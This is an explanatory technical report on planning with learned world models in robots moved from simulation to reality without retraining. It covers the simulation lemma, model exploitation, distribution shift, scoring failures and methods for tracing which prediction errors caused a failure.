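# Planning with a learned environment model after a move from simulation to reality, without retraining

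## Planning with a learned model, and what changes at deployment

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act by trying actions and collecting rewards. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also fits a model of its environment to experience and uses the model's predictions to compare actions before taking them. Robots that learn this way often train in a simulator, a hand-built program that imitates the robot and its surroundings, because a simulated fall doesn't damage anything. Engineers then copy the trained agent onto a real robot. The real floor may be slightly more slippery than the simulated one, and the camera may sit slightly off its simulated position, but the agent still acts on predictions it learned in the simulator. The engineers want to know whether it can still do its job safely without further training.

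Most published tests use simulators rather than real machines. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *stable-worldmodel*, attribute this to the money, time and technical effort needed to move models and controllers into real environments. In many studies, then, the deployment environment (the place where the trained agent has to work) is a second simulator with something changed.

### States, actions and returns

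The standard description of such a problem is the Markov decision process. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) defines it by a set of states S, a set of actions A(s) for each state, a transition function T(s, a, s′) giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward r(s, a, s′) for that transition. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

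As an example, suppose a floor has six cells. The bottom row is A, B, C from left to right, and the top row is D, E, F, with D above A. The agent starts in A and has to reach C, moving one cell at a time. Each move gives a reward of −1, except the move into C, which gives 10 and ends the episode.

The return is the sum of rewards, with later ones counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the route through B has a return of −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and the detour through D, E and F has a return of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 0.729 × 10 = 4.58. Discounting favors quick arrival, though usually less strongly than it does here. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024), γ is 0.99, and a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. A policy is a rule that maps what the agent observes to an action. The best policy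 on this floor is to go right in A and right in B.

The simulator of this floor is a few lines of hand-written code. The learned model (often called a world model) is a table that the agent fills in as it moves, with entries such as "in A, going right leads to B, reward −1". If the agent never entered F in training, the table is blank there. On a robot with a camera, neural networks replace the table. Maes and colleagues describe the usual pair: an encoder that compresses an observation into a short list of numbers, called the latent state, and a predictor that outputs the next latent state from the current one and an action.

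The blank entry for F is a gap between the learned model and the simulator, and it would exist even if the agent were never deployed. A different gap appears when the simulator is wrong about reality. Suppose that on the real floor every move has a one-in-five chance of failing and leaving the agent where it was. The same policy now earns 7.13 on average instead of the 8 predicted in simulation, a transfer gap of 0.87. A learned model that matched the simulator perfectly would not reduce this gap. The two gaps require different evidence. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a physics simulator may come with stated conditions under which it holds. A learned model rests on assumptions about its data and about how far it generalizes.

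### Three uses of a learned model

The agent can consult its model when it makes a decision. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts this with background planning, in which the agent uses the model to improve itself while it is not interacting with the real environment.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind that plans each move by tree search. MuZero uses three learned functions. The first turns past observations into a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a candidate action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The third takes a hidden state and predicts a policy, which indicates the promising actions, and a value, which is the return to expect from then on. Before each move,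 MuZero builds a tree of possible continuations, running 800 simulations in board games and 50 in Atari games. It then samples an action with probability proportional to how often the search visited it. The hidden state is trained only to support good predictions of reward, value and policy, so it need not resemble the true state of the game.

How much search helps seems to depend on how accurate the model is. In Go, the trained MuZero matched a search that used the true rules, even with 10 seconds per move, compared with about 0.1 in training. In Atari, the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that this was perhaps because the model was less accurate there. In both tests, the environment was the same in training and play.

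Model predictive control (MPC) also plans at decision time, and it is the more common choice for robots, whose actions are continuous quantities such as pushes and torques. The planner proposes short sequences of actions, runs each through the learned model and picks the best. The robot carries out only the beginning of that sequence, then the planner plans again from new sensor readings. Between readings, the plan runs open loop, meaning without new observations.

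Agents in the Dreamer family instead use the learned model to train a policy. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) train a world model on recorded experience and use it to predict 16 steps ahead from recorded situations. A critic network estimates the return beyond those steps, and the policy, an actor network, shifts towards actions with higher estimated returns. When Dreamer acts, it samples from the actor without looking ahead.

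Wang and colleagues observe that a policy trained in imagination may never query the model again after deployment, yet may keep the biases it learned during that training. The first point is only partly true of Dreamer, because its actor reads a latent state produced by the world model's encoder and recurrent network, which must still run on the robot. An unfamiliar camera image can therefore disrupt a Dreamer agent's behavior even though the agent no longer plans.

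Dyna-Q mixes real and imagined updates. It keeps a table of values Q(s, a), each an estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. As the pseudocode in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) sets it out, the agent takes a real action, corrects Q with the result, and writes the result into its model. Then, N times over, it picks a remembered state and action, looks up the model's prediction and corrects Q again. Both kinds of correction use one formula, with α as the learning rate:

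Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

On the six-cell floor, let α be 0.5 and let every value start at zero. The agent goes from A to B, and Q(A, right) drops to −0.5. It goes on to C, and Q(B, right) rises to 5. One imagined repeat of the first move then raises Q(A, right) to −0.5 + 0.5 × (−1 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.5) = 1.5. The reward at the goal now affects the value of moving right from A, although the agent has not moved again. Dyna treats imagined transitions "as if they had actually occurred", in the words of *Dyna-Style Planning with Linear Function Approximation and Prioritized Sweeping* (2012). In a maze described in *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey*, Dyna needed 62,000 real steps where plain Q-learning needed 531,000, but used about six times as much computation.

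A frozen Dyna-Q agent benefits much less from its model. Unless someone adds planning at deployment, the agent looks up the highest-valued action in Q and doesn't use the model. Jin and colleagues note that even with learning switched on, Dyna-Q needs many training steps to update its model after a change as small as a moved obstacle.

### One round of the cross-entropy method

The planner inside MPC is often the cross-entropy method, which needs nothing from the model except predictions. *Model-Predictive Control via Cross-Entropy and Gradient-Based Optimization* (2020) gives the usual recipe:

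1. Draw a batch of action sequences from a bell curve, with a mean and a spread for each action in the sequence.
2. Run every sequence through the learned model and add up its predicted rewards or costs.
3. Keep the best few.
4. Reset the means and spreads to those of the sequences kept, and return to the first step.

After some rounds the controller executes the first action, discards the rest and starts afresh from the new state.

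A cart on a track shows the arithmetic. It stands at 0 metres and should stand at 2. According to the learned model, a push of size u moves it u metres. The plan has two pushes, and its cost is the distance from the target after the first push plus the distance after the second. Both means start at 0 and both spreads at 1. The first batch has five candidates:

| Pushes | Predicted positions (m) | Cost |
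|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 4.0 |
| 1.2, 0.6 | 1.2, 1.8 | 1.0 |
| −0.7, 0.9 | −0.7, 0.2 | 4.5 |
| 1.6, −0.4 | 1.6, 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.8 | 2.7 |

The second and fourth plans have the lowest predicted costs. Their average, (1.4, 0.1), becomes the new mean, and the new spreads are 0.2 and 0.5. In one round, the predicted cost of the mean plan has fallen from 4.0 to 1.1. The next batch will vary mostly in the second push, which has the larger spread. Further rounds would slowly move the mean towards the ideal plan, a push of 2 followed by none.

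Suppose the controller stops planning here, applies the first push of 1.4, and discards the second. The real track has more friction than the simulated one, so the cart comes to rest at 1.1 metres. The model still has the wrong friction and its predictions will be wrong again, but the next plan at least starts from the cart's actual position.

Real planners differ from this mainly in scale. *Efficient transfer learning and online adaptation with latent variable models* (2018) draws 500 sequences per round. The version that Maes and colleagues publish always includes the current mean among the candidates, as the first row of the table does, and lets the user decide how many actions to execute before replanning. In *DexLatentWorld* (2026), a system for robot manipulation, the search runs over latent actions, which are compact codes for motion. The first bell curve comes from codes inferred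 from training data, so the search starts among motions similar to those the model was trained on. This is desirable because any planner that searches for the lowest predicted cost will also find plans whose cost the model underestimates.

### What "without retraining" permits

*Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* uses separate equations for the two ways an agent changes as it runs. A state-update function computes the agent's next internal state from its current one, its last action and the new observation. A learning algorithm changes the parameters (network weights or table entries), usually more slowly. Freezing an agent switches off the learning algorithm but leaves the state update running.

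A frozen agent can replan at every step, update its latent state from incoming observations, and keep a memory of recent ones. It must not take a gradient step on its encoder, predictor, actor or critic using data from the deployment environment, or overwrite a learned table. Fine-tuning on even a few minutes of real data counts as retraining.

In the cart example, replanning from 1.1 metres is allowed, but refitting the model so that a push of u moves the cart only 0.8u counts as retraining. If the designers had trained the model on many tracks, with friction as an extra input, the agent could estimate friction from its last few pushes and feed the estimate to the model without changing any weights. *Efficient transfer learning and online adaptation with latent variable models* takes a similar approach, keeping the dynamics network fixed in a new environment and using latent variables to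 account for the differences.

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) counts learning from the interaction history as adaptation, even when the network's parameters stay fixed. This is a reasonable objection to calling such an agent unadapted, since "frozen" describes only its weights and its behaviour may still adjust.

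The method of Jin and colleagues is a borderline case of planning without retraining. At deployment, it plans on a scratch copy of the trained Q-table and leaves the original unchanged, so the value function stays frozen. It also writes each newly observed transition into the model table, which is learning on a strict reading, although Jin and colleagues describe the approach as needing no additional training.

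Zero-shot transfer is a separate condition that depends on what the agent was trained on. If its training data included recordings from the real robot, its deployment on that robot is not zero-shot, even if the agent is frozen after training.

### What can shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the training and deployment environments that changes what the agent encounters. It helps to ask which part of the interaction changed. The grid examples below come from a 30 × 30 grid that Wibowo and colleagues built, and the robot examples come from simulated benchmarks they reviewed.

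| What changes | On a robot | On a grid |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The objects and the table have other colours or textures | The agent starts on the right side instead of the bottom |
| Dynamics | A KUKA arm replaces the Panda arm used in training | Obstacles that stood still now move one cell per step |
| Observation | The camera moves, turns or changes its field of view | The agent's view of nearby cells slides by one cell along both axes |
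| Reward | Rewards carried random noise in training and carry none in evaluation | The cost of a move rises from 0.0001 to 0.1, and the prize for the goal falls from 10 to 1 |
| Action execution | Random noise disturbs every motor command | The program rounds its action scores to coarse steps before choosing |

The boundaries between classes are partly conventional. Wibowo and colleagues classify a repainted table as a change in starting state, because the scene is fixed when the episode begins. They keep the observation class for changes in sensing, such as a moved camera, although both changes give the encoder unfamiliar pixels. Swapping the arm changes how the robot moves and how it looks, so it belongs in two rows.

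Their scheme has no row called action execution. They put noise on motor commands under dynamics, because they define the action as the command before the noise, and they put effects like rounding in a class called policy implementation. This report pairs the two because, from the planner's side, both can make the action that takes effect differ from the one the unaltered program would have carried out.

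The size of the loss depends heavily on the kind of shift. Wibowo and colleagues collect results from Robust-Gymnasium, a benchmark of disturbances, for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The policy was trained with PPO, a method that uses no learned model, so the results give a sense of proportion but are not evidence about planning. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 removed 84% of the return when added to the observations and 34% when added to the actions, though Wibowo and colleagues warn that equal standard deviations need not mean equally severe disturbances. A policy trained with noisy rewards later scored 18% higher in noise-free conditions than a separately trained policy without that noise, but this does not show how one policy responds to a shift.

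A change of reward also affects the three uses of a model differently. Dreamer's actor and Dyna-Q's table have the old reward built into them. A planner of the *DexLatentWorld* type takes its cost from a formula supplied for each task, so an engineer can replace the formula without changing any weights. This isn't possible if the model itself predicts the reward, as in MuZero.

### Performance and safety

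Return measures performance, as does success rate, the share of episodes in which the agent reaches its goal. Safety should be measured separately, by counting collisions or violations of a stated constraint. Jin and colleagues express the constraint as a set of states that the agent must not leave, and this set may differ at each time step. Wang and colleagues also keep a safety cost separate from the reward.

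Suppose that, in the six-cell example, a power cable lies across B in the real building, where the simulator had bare floor. The frozen agent drives over the cable and reaches C in two moves, committing one violation in every episode. Its return is still 8 and its success rate is still 100%, so someone monitoring only the return would miss the change.

In the next example, the cable is gone and a door between B and C is shut. The agent has a safety shield, a check that replaces any action that cannot be shown to be safe. Whenever the agent tries to push against the door, the shield makes it wait instead. The agent never hits anything, but it also never reaches its goal, and its return falls towards −10 as it loses one point per step. Jin and colleagues saw the same thing in one of their test grids, where an agent with a simple stop-when-unsafe shield avoided the new obstacles but got stuck.

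Including safety in the reward hides the difference between unsafe and inefficient behavior but does not remove it. In their grids, Jin and colleagues assign a reward of 50 for reaching the goal, −50 for a collision and −1 for each step. Before discounting, one collision lowers the return as much as fifty wasted steps, so a low return alone does not show whether the agent crashed or took too many steps.

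Wang and colleagues point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in something the agent needs to know to choose the safe action. The cable, for example, changes no reward, so a model trained only to predict rewards and values, as MuZero's is, need not learn to represent it, even if cables had been present in training. Common evaluation practice would miss the cable too. Maes and colleagues report the success rate, the time to reach the goal and the computing time per planning step for each method and altered environment, but they don't report collisions.

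## How model errors become bad decisions

Many errors in a learned model are harmless. For example, a wrong entry for F does no harm if the agent on the six-cell floor never goes near F. An error matters when it changes the agent's choice of action or makes the predicted return differ from the actual return. Differences in return are easier to analyse, because one can hold the policy fixed and compare its return in the model with its return in reality.

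### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, limits how far a policy's real return can be from its predicted return. Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1, so no return can exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Suppose also that the learned model and reality differ only in their transition probabilities. Total variation distance measures this difference as the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the model predicts that a robot's foot always holds, and the real foot slips one time in a hundred, the distance is 0.01. Let e be the largest such distance in any state, given the policy's actions.

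Write V(s) for the real return from state s and V̂(s) for the predicted one. Each equals the immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. The immediate rewards cancel, which leaves

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ [P(s′) − P̂(s′)] V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

where P(s′) and P̂(s′) are the real and the modelled probabilities of arriving in s′.

The sum with P − P̂ is the cost of predicting the wrong next state. At worst, the model shifts probability e from the least valuable state to the most valuable one. Their values differ by at most 1/(1 − γ), so this part is at most γe/(1 − γ). The remaining sum carries forward the value errors of later states. If D is the largest value error anywhere, this part is at most γD. Therefore D ≤ γe/(1 − γ) + γD, and solving for D gives

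D ≤ γe / (1 − γ)²

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) reflects how much a single wrong step can lower the return, and the other reflects how many steps can go wrong. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) presents the proof in much this way and adds a term for errors in the predicted rewards.

Now let e be 0.01. With γ = 0.9, the largest possible return is 10 and the bound is 0.9, so the prediction is still informative. With an equally accurate model and γ = 0.99, the largest possible return is 100 and the bound is 99, so the lemma rules out almost nothing.

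The same arithmetic applies to safety if one replaces the reward with a penalty of 1 for every step that breaks a constraint. The guarantee is weak at γ = 0.9, where a policy with no predicted collisions could still have a discounted collision count of up to 0.9 in reality.

The distance e between the learned model and reality is at most the distance between the model and the simulator plus the distance between the simulator and reality. It can be smaller because the two errors can partly cancel. Suppose the two distances are 0.004 and 0.006. Collecting more simulated data can reduce only the 0.004, so even if the model became a perfect copy of the simulator, the bound at γ = 0.99 would still be about 59 out of 100. Engineers can measure the model's error relative to the simulator as often as they like, but they need real data to measure the simulator's error.

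### How errors accumulate, and why the bound is loose

The derivation lets the model misplace a further e of probability at every step. At e = 0.01, this amounts to all the probability after 100 steps and to twice the available probability after 200, which is impossible. Lobel and Parr avoid the double counting by tracking the overlap between the predicted and real distributions of states. After t steps the overlap is at least (1 − e)ᵗ, or 37% after 100 steps. If the predicted rewards are correct, their bound is

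D ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − e))

This gives 49.7 out of 100 at γ = 0.99, and 0.83 out of 10 at γ = 0.9.

No general bound can be lower, and Lobel and Parr prove this with a two-state example. The first state gives a reward of 1 per step, and the second gives no reward and can't be left. The agent always stays in the first state in one environment, but in the other it has a 1% chance at each step of dropping into the second. At γ = 0.99, the returns are 100 and 50.3. A walking robot that has a 1% chance of falling at each step and can't get up would be close to this example if its model didn't include falls.

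Most errors do much less harm, so the bound is often too loose to use. On the six-cell floor, a one-in-five chance of a failed move means e is 0.2. Rewards there range from −1 to 10, which multiplies the bound by 11 and brings it to 198, even though returns under such rewards cannot differ by more than 110. The actual gap was 0.87, because an agent whose move fails can try again, and the lemma does not account for such recovery.

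*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvement has to come from changing what the model learns to predict well, since tightening the analysis further would help little. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses a version of the lemma that replaces the worst-case e with the average error over the states and actions that the policy visits in the model, although its constant is twice as large. An error at F no longer counts if the policy never goes there. But the average applies to only one policy, and a different policy may visit states where the model is much less accurate.

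Errors also accumulate within a single predicted plan. A model usually predicts one step at a time, starting each prediction from the previous one. In a system where small differences in position grow by 10% per step, an error of 1 centimetre in the first prediction becomes 1.17 metres after 50 steps, even if the model makes no further mistakes. The error keeps growing as long as the plan runs open loop.

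### Choosing a policy in the model

So far the policy was fixed. An agent that uses its model to select a policy can also lose value by selecting the wrong one. Lobel and Parr show that the selected policy can fall short of the best policy in the real environment by up to 2D.

The doubling occurs because the model can underrate one policy and overrate another. For example, with γ = 0.9 and D = 0.9, suppose the best policy earns 8 in reality but the model predicts 7.1, while another policy earns 6.3 and the model predicts 7.2. Both predictions are off by 0.9, which is within the bound, yet the agent selects the worse policy and loses 1.7. The loss could approach but not exceed 1.8. At γ = 0.99, doubling even the tight bound gives 99.5 out of 100.

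This loss differs from the transfer gap, which is only 0.9 in the example (7.2 − 6.3). An agent can have a small transfer gap and still perform badly if its model underrated a much better policy that the agent never tried.

### Model exploitation

The doubled bound is a worst case, but ordinary errors do not average out, because the planner compares many plans and keeps the one with the best predicted outcome. This favours plans whose outcomes the model overestimates.

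Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans for the cart, all of which would leave it 0.5 metres from its target. The model's predicted distances have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, so the model looks unbiased when tested on randomly chosen plans. But the planner picks the plan with the lowest predicted distance, which is on average 3.24 standard deviations below the true distance. It therefore expects the cart to stop about 0.18 metres from the target, when the cart will actually stop 0.5 metres away.

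The overestimate grows slowly as the planner searches more plans. It is about 1.5 standard deviations for 10 plans, 2.5 for 100 and 3.9 for 10,000. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) approximates it as σ√(2 log N), where σ is the standard deviation and N is the number of plans. This gives 3.7 standard deviations for 1,000 plans, somewhat above the exact average. The paper also points out that an error shared by every plan does not affect the choice of plan, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. Statisticians call this overestimation the optimizer's curse, and reinforcement learning researchers usually call it model exploitation.

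When all the plans are equally good, the planner overestimates the return of the plan it picks but loses nothing by picking it. The loss appears when the model is less reliable for some plans than for others. Suppose 500 plans resemble the training data, each with a true return of 8 and a typical prediction error of 0.1. Another 500 plans are unlike the training data, each with a true return of 7 and a typical error of 0.5. The highest predicted return is about 8.3 among the familiar plans and about 8.5 among the unfamiliar ones, so the planner will usually choose an unfamiliar plan and get a return of 7 instead of 8.

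A distribution shift makes this worse by increasing the model's errors, often unevenly, since only some plans lead into the changed part of the environment. Without retraining, the agent also cannot correct these errors. During training, an agent that tries an overrated plan records a worse result than predicted, and the next model update lowers the prediction. A frozen agent may instead choose the same overrated plan each time it returns to the same situation.

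*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) states that when a planner minimises a distance in latent space, nothing in that objective keeps the chosen actions, or the latent states the model predicts for them, within the range of the training data. The search therefore concentrates on errors that are rare in the data. A test on held-out data from the same source would hardly detect them.

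Planners that follow gradients can find these errors without trying many plans. They calculate how a small change in each action would alter the predicted cost, then change all the actions in the direction that lowers it. Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, compare the results to adversarial inputs, the slightly altered images that cause an image classifier to fail. They trained the model on recorded states and actions that they had altered in the direction that most increased its prediction error. On Push-T, a simulated task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block to a target pose, this raised open-loop success from 54% to 82% with one gradient planner and from 78% to 94% with the cross-entropy method. But in a task of steering past a wall, open-loop success with the cross-entropy method fell from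 74% to 30%. A frozen agent could use this training because it takes place before deployment, though these results come from planning without any shift.

Maes and colleagues suspect that model exploitation explains one of their own results. They trained several methods on the same recordings of an expert doing Push-T. LeWM, a compact model that learns its encoder and predictor together, succeeded in 94% of trials. TD-MPC2, which plans using learned predictions of reward and value, succeeded in 12%. They conjecture that TD-MPC2 proposed actions unlike the expert's and that its predictor wrongly forecast good outcomes for them. They also checked their implementation of TD-MPC2 on tasks where it could gather its own data during training.

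MuZero has a partial safeguard against model errors. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) trained 20 or 30 agents in each of three games and compared the values that the learned models predicted with the true ones. The predictions became less accurate as the policy being evaluated departed from the one that had gathered the data. However, MuZero's tree search gives more attention to actions that its policy network favours, and the model is more accurate for those actions. This safeguard depends on the policy network still favouring good actions. After the environment changes, it may favour actions that used to work, and the search will be slow to consider alternatives. The study didn't test this, because it trained and evaluated each agent in the same game.

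### Why average prediction error is a poor guide

Even if bad predictions cause bad decisions, the evidence is weak for deploying a model whenever its average prediction error is low. Maes and colleagues ran 256 Push-T trials at each of four levels of difficulty. The trials began from expert training data, held-out expert data, recordings of a policy acting at random, and random recordings in which colours, shapes, sizes and backgrounds were also changed. For each trial, they recorded whether the plan succeeded and the model's mean squared prediction error.

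Prediction error rose with the degree of shift. But at each level of shift, the errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped, so no one could have told from the error alone which plans would fail. This held for both LeWM and PLDM, another model that plans in latent space. Maes and colleagues infer that unfamiliar inputs cause the failures, rather than the size of the prediction error. But one would also expect this overlap if a few specific errors decided the outcome, because averaging over the whole trajectory and latent state would hide them. Their data do not distinguish between these explanations.

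A high success rate does not show that the model's predictions are good, either. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) reports that planning succeeded in 91% of episodes in PointMaze, a simulated maze. Yet the plan with the best score at the end of a search was no more likely to succeed than one picked at random from the same search. Wider search and replanning had made up for the poor ranking. An agent that ranked plans this poorly might do much worse where the first wrong move can cause failure, such as when driving beside a ledge.

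### Errors in scoring plans

A planner scores each prediction, and the scoring can be flawed even when the prediction is accurate. Suppose a controller plans ten steps, scores each plan by its distance from the goal at step ten, and carries out five steps before planning again. A plan that stays still for five steps and then moves to the goal, reaching it at step ten, gets a perfect score. The controller stays still for those five steps, replans, and may do the same again.

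*Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* (Vesessook and Yang, ICML 2026) identifies this mismatch as a cause of failures that can look like model errors. In its experiments, scoring plans at the point where the controller would stop and replan restored performance on Push-T and on a two-room navigation task. Adding up costs along the way, rather than counting only the final distance, largely restored performance on a broader set of tasks.

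Better timing was not enough when the route to the goal first led away from it. In the Far Door test, the best method that reduced each plan to a single latent score succeeded 26.5% of the time. Methods that set waypoints and used a separate controller to reach them succeeded between 78.8% and 92.7% of the time. Vesessook and Yang say the learned representation was usable in these cases, but the planner used it poorly. They add that retrieving the nearest recorded example was a strong competitor.

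Jia and colleagues distinguish search failures from scoring failures by having the planner score a known solution to the task. If that solution scores better than every plan the planner tried, the search failed to find it. If some unsuccessful plan scores at least as well, the scoring is at fault, and more search would not reliably help.

Most failures on Push-T came from the search. In 29 of 34 failures with DINO-WM, a model built on a pretrained image encoder, the known solution scored better than every candidate the search tried. The same was true in 23 of 28 failures with JEPA-WM, a similar model. On Metaworld, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, all 67 failures with DINO-WM came from the scoring instead.

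The planner scored each plan by the latent distance between its predicted outcome and the goal. Jia and colleagues checked this score by applying the same formula to the images that the simulator produced after each plan. Given a random successful plan and a random failed one, the formula ranks the successful plan higher 94% of the time when applied to real outcomes, but only 54% of the time when applied to predicted outcomes, which is barely better than chance. The poor ranking therefore came from the predictions, not the formula. In all 68 failures of the best-scoring plan on Metaworld, the real distance to the goal was greater than the predicted distance, typically by a factor of 2.3.

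These planners' results were also consistent with the optimizer's curse. When Jia and colleagues repeated the Metaworld search with four times as many candidates, the predicted cost fell in 108 of 112 tasks, but successes with DINO-WM fell from 45 to 43. Successes with JEPA-WM rose from 27 to 34, a change that could easily be due to chance. On Push-T, where the predictions were better, the larger search raised successes from 62 to 70 out of 96 with DINO-WM and from 68 to 70 with JEPA-WM.

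One experiment tested whether model error was responsible by storing the model's numbers less precisely, which made the model worse, while keeping the Push-T tasks and the planner unchanged. At full precision, 22% of DINO-WM's failures came from the scoring. This rose to 80% at 6 bits per number and 91% at 4 bits. JEPA-WM was less affected by the rounding, and most of its failures came from the scoring only at 4 bits or fewer. This is good evidence that prediction error by itself can turn search failures into scoring failures. It is only indirect evidence about distribution shift, because the environment stayed the same.

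Two models trained on recordings of real robots were tested on planning in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, which reverses the usual move from simulation to reality. Every failure came from the scoring. However, the tasks were easy. An arm that did not move at all solved 69 of 90, while the planners solved 75 and 80.

### Finding the errors that caused a failure

When a few errors matter much more than the rest, average error is uninformative. *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to identify those few errors after a failure. It defines the gap as the return of one recorded run in the real environment minus the average return that the same policy earns in the world model. If the recorded run scores 15 and the policy averages 21 in the model, the gap is −6. Because the real return comes from a single run, the gap also includes that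 run's good or bad luck.

For each time step, the method sets the replay to use either the recorded transition or the world model's prediction, in which case the policy acts on the predicted result. If the replay reaches a state that differs from the recording, the model has to supply every later step, because nobody knows what the real environment would have done from there. Using only recorded transitions reproduces the recorded return, and using only predictions gives the model's return. Replays that mix the two show which real transitions lost the agent points.

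Errors can interact, so flipping each switch on its own is not enough to measure its contribution. Li and colleagues instead use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors. It credits each switch with the average change from flipping it, taken over every order in which the switches could be flipped.

In an invented example, the gap is 6 points and two steps are harmful. Flipping only the early step recovers all 6 points, because the game then leaves the recorded course and the model supplies everything that follows. Flipping only the late step recovers 2. If the early step is flipped first, it receives 6 points and the late step 0. If the late step is flipped first, it receives 2 and the early step the other 4. Averaged over both orders, the early step receives 5 points and the late step 1, which add up to the gap. As the example shows, letting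 the model take over after a departure tends to give early steps a larger share of the gap.

A run of T steps has 2ᵀ possible settings, too many to try them all, so Li and colleagues search from coarse to fine. They cut the run in half, treat each half as one large step and estimate its credit. They discard any block whose credit is close to zero, halve the others and repeat. A run of 1,860 steps takes 11 rounds. Once few enough blocks remain, the method tries every combination of them instead of sampling.

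### Blackouts, imagined points and missed falls

Li and colleagues first tested the method on errors they had planted. The unaltered Atari game Pong served as the world model, and a version in which the screen occasionally went black served as reality. A trained agent scored 21 in the model but 15 in reality. Two of the 15 blackouts accounted for the whole loss. One occurred at step 536, but the agent did not lose the point until step 600, so a search for errors near the moment of failure would have missed it. In a simulated platform game, a sideways wind cut ten jumps short, and undoing its effect on two of them restored the full return.

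These results support the method and the idea that few disturbances matter, but they provide little evidence about planners because the agents tested used no learned model. To get that evidence, Li and colleagues turned to two learned models, again with a simulator standing in for reality.

DIAMOND is a learned model that generates Pong frame by frame, and its policy had trained entirely inside it. Over 48 runs, the model overpredicted the score by an average of 0.6 points after 100 steps, 5.8 after 500, 11.9 after 1,000 and 23.9 after 2,000. It never underpredicted at any of the lengths tested. The error grew roughly linearly, by about 12 points per 1,000 steps. DIAMOND had learned from a version of the game that always executed the agent's chosen action, whereas the test version repeated the previous action a quarter of the time. Some of the overprediction therefore comes from the changed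 dynamics and some from the model's errors about the original game.

A planner using LeWM to move a cube with a simulated robot arm failed in 23 of 30 episodes, and the model had predicted success in 21 of those failures. This is an example of model exploitation. The planner searches for plans that succeed in the model, so a prediction of success is almost automatic and is weak evidence of the actual outcome. An operator who relied on the predictions to decide when to stop the arm would have had a warning in only 2 of the 23 failures.

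There was no list of planted errors to compare with this time, so Li and colleagues tested their rankings by repair. They inserted real transitions into the model's prediction, beginning with the step that had received the most credit, and counted how many it took for the model to predict the real outcome. They compared this with ranking the steps by ordinary prediction error:

| Ranking of steps | DIAMOND: steps needed, of 100 | LeWM: blocks needed, of 10 |
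|---|---|---|
| By credit for the gap | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| By error in the predicted image | 6.0 | not available |
| By error in a latent description | 7.3 | 6.4 |

The advantage is less certain than the averages suggest. In Pong, 14 runs were available for repair, and the difference from ranking by image error could be due to chance. The two figures for credit also come from different ways of ordering the steps. The better order in Pong put first the steps whose credit pointed in the same direction as the gap, while the better order for LeWM used only the size of the credit. Ordering by size in Pong raises the average from 2.7 to 5.4, barely better than 6.0. LeWM's errors were also less concentrated, as only 18 of its 45 failures could be repaired with fewer than five of the ten blocks.

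A low average error can hide a safety problem. The clearest example is a model of a walking humanoid, whose predictions Li and colleagues compared with a physics simulator in 1,691 clips. The median gap was 0.004, on a scale where 1 is the maximum return. The robot fell in 28 clips, and in 23 of those the model predicted that it would stay up. The 28 clips cover only five separate falls, so the exact proportion means little, but failing to predict a fall is the kind of error that matters most for safety.

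In one of these falls, the robot tipped over backwards while getting up from the floor. The model's largest errors, up to 250 millimetres, came at about the time of the fall, but replacing the four worst stretches with real data closed just 3% of the gap. The blamed stretches came earlier and had errors of only 14 and 16 millimetres. Replacing ten stretches chosen by their credit closed the gap.

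In another case, a simulated car was waiting at a red light. When a learned video model generated the camera images, the red faded within a second, the light was green by two seconds, and the car drove off. Over ten runs the car moved 3.28 metres on average, compared with 0.09 metres when the images came from a reconstruction of the original drive. The model kept the light red when it predicted a short stretch from the reconstructed images, and the light changed only when the model continued from its own output. A test of short predictions would therefore have missed the error, as would the standard driving score, which has no term for red lights. Li and colleagues picked the humanoid fall and the car by hand as illustrations, so these cases don't show how common such failures are.

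The method assumes that few steps matter, that errors at those steps all push the return in the same direction, and that errors in the same block do not interact strongly. If a block contains both a helpful error and a harmful one, they could cancel and lead the search to discard both. With LeWM, the interactions were about as large as the credits, and the method gave exact credits only because ten blocks are few enough to try in every combination. The theory also assumes that the recorded state contains everything that influences what happens next, but a camera image of a real robot often leaves out influences such as the friction under a foot.

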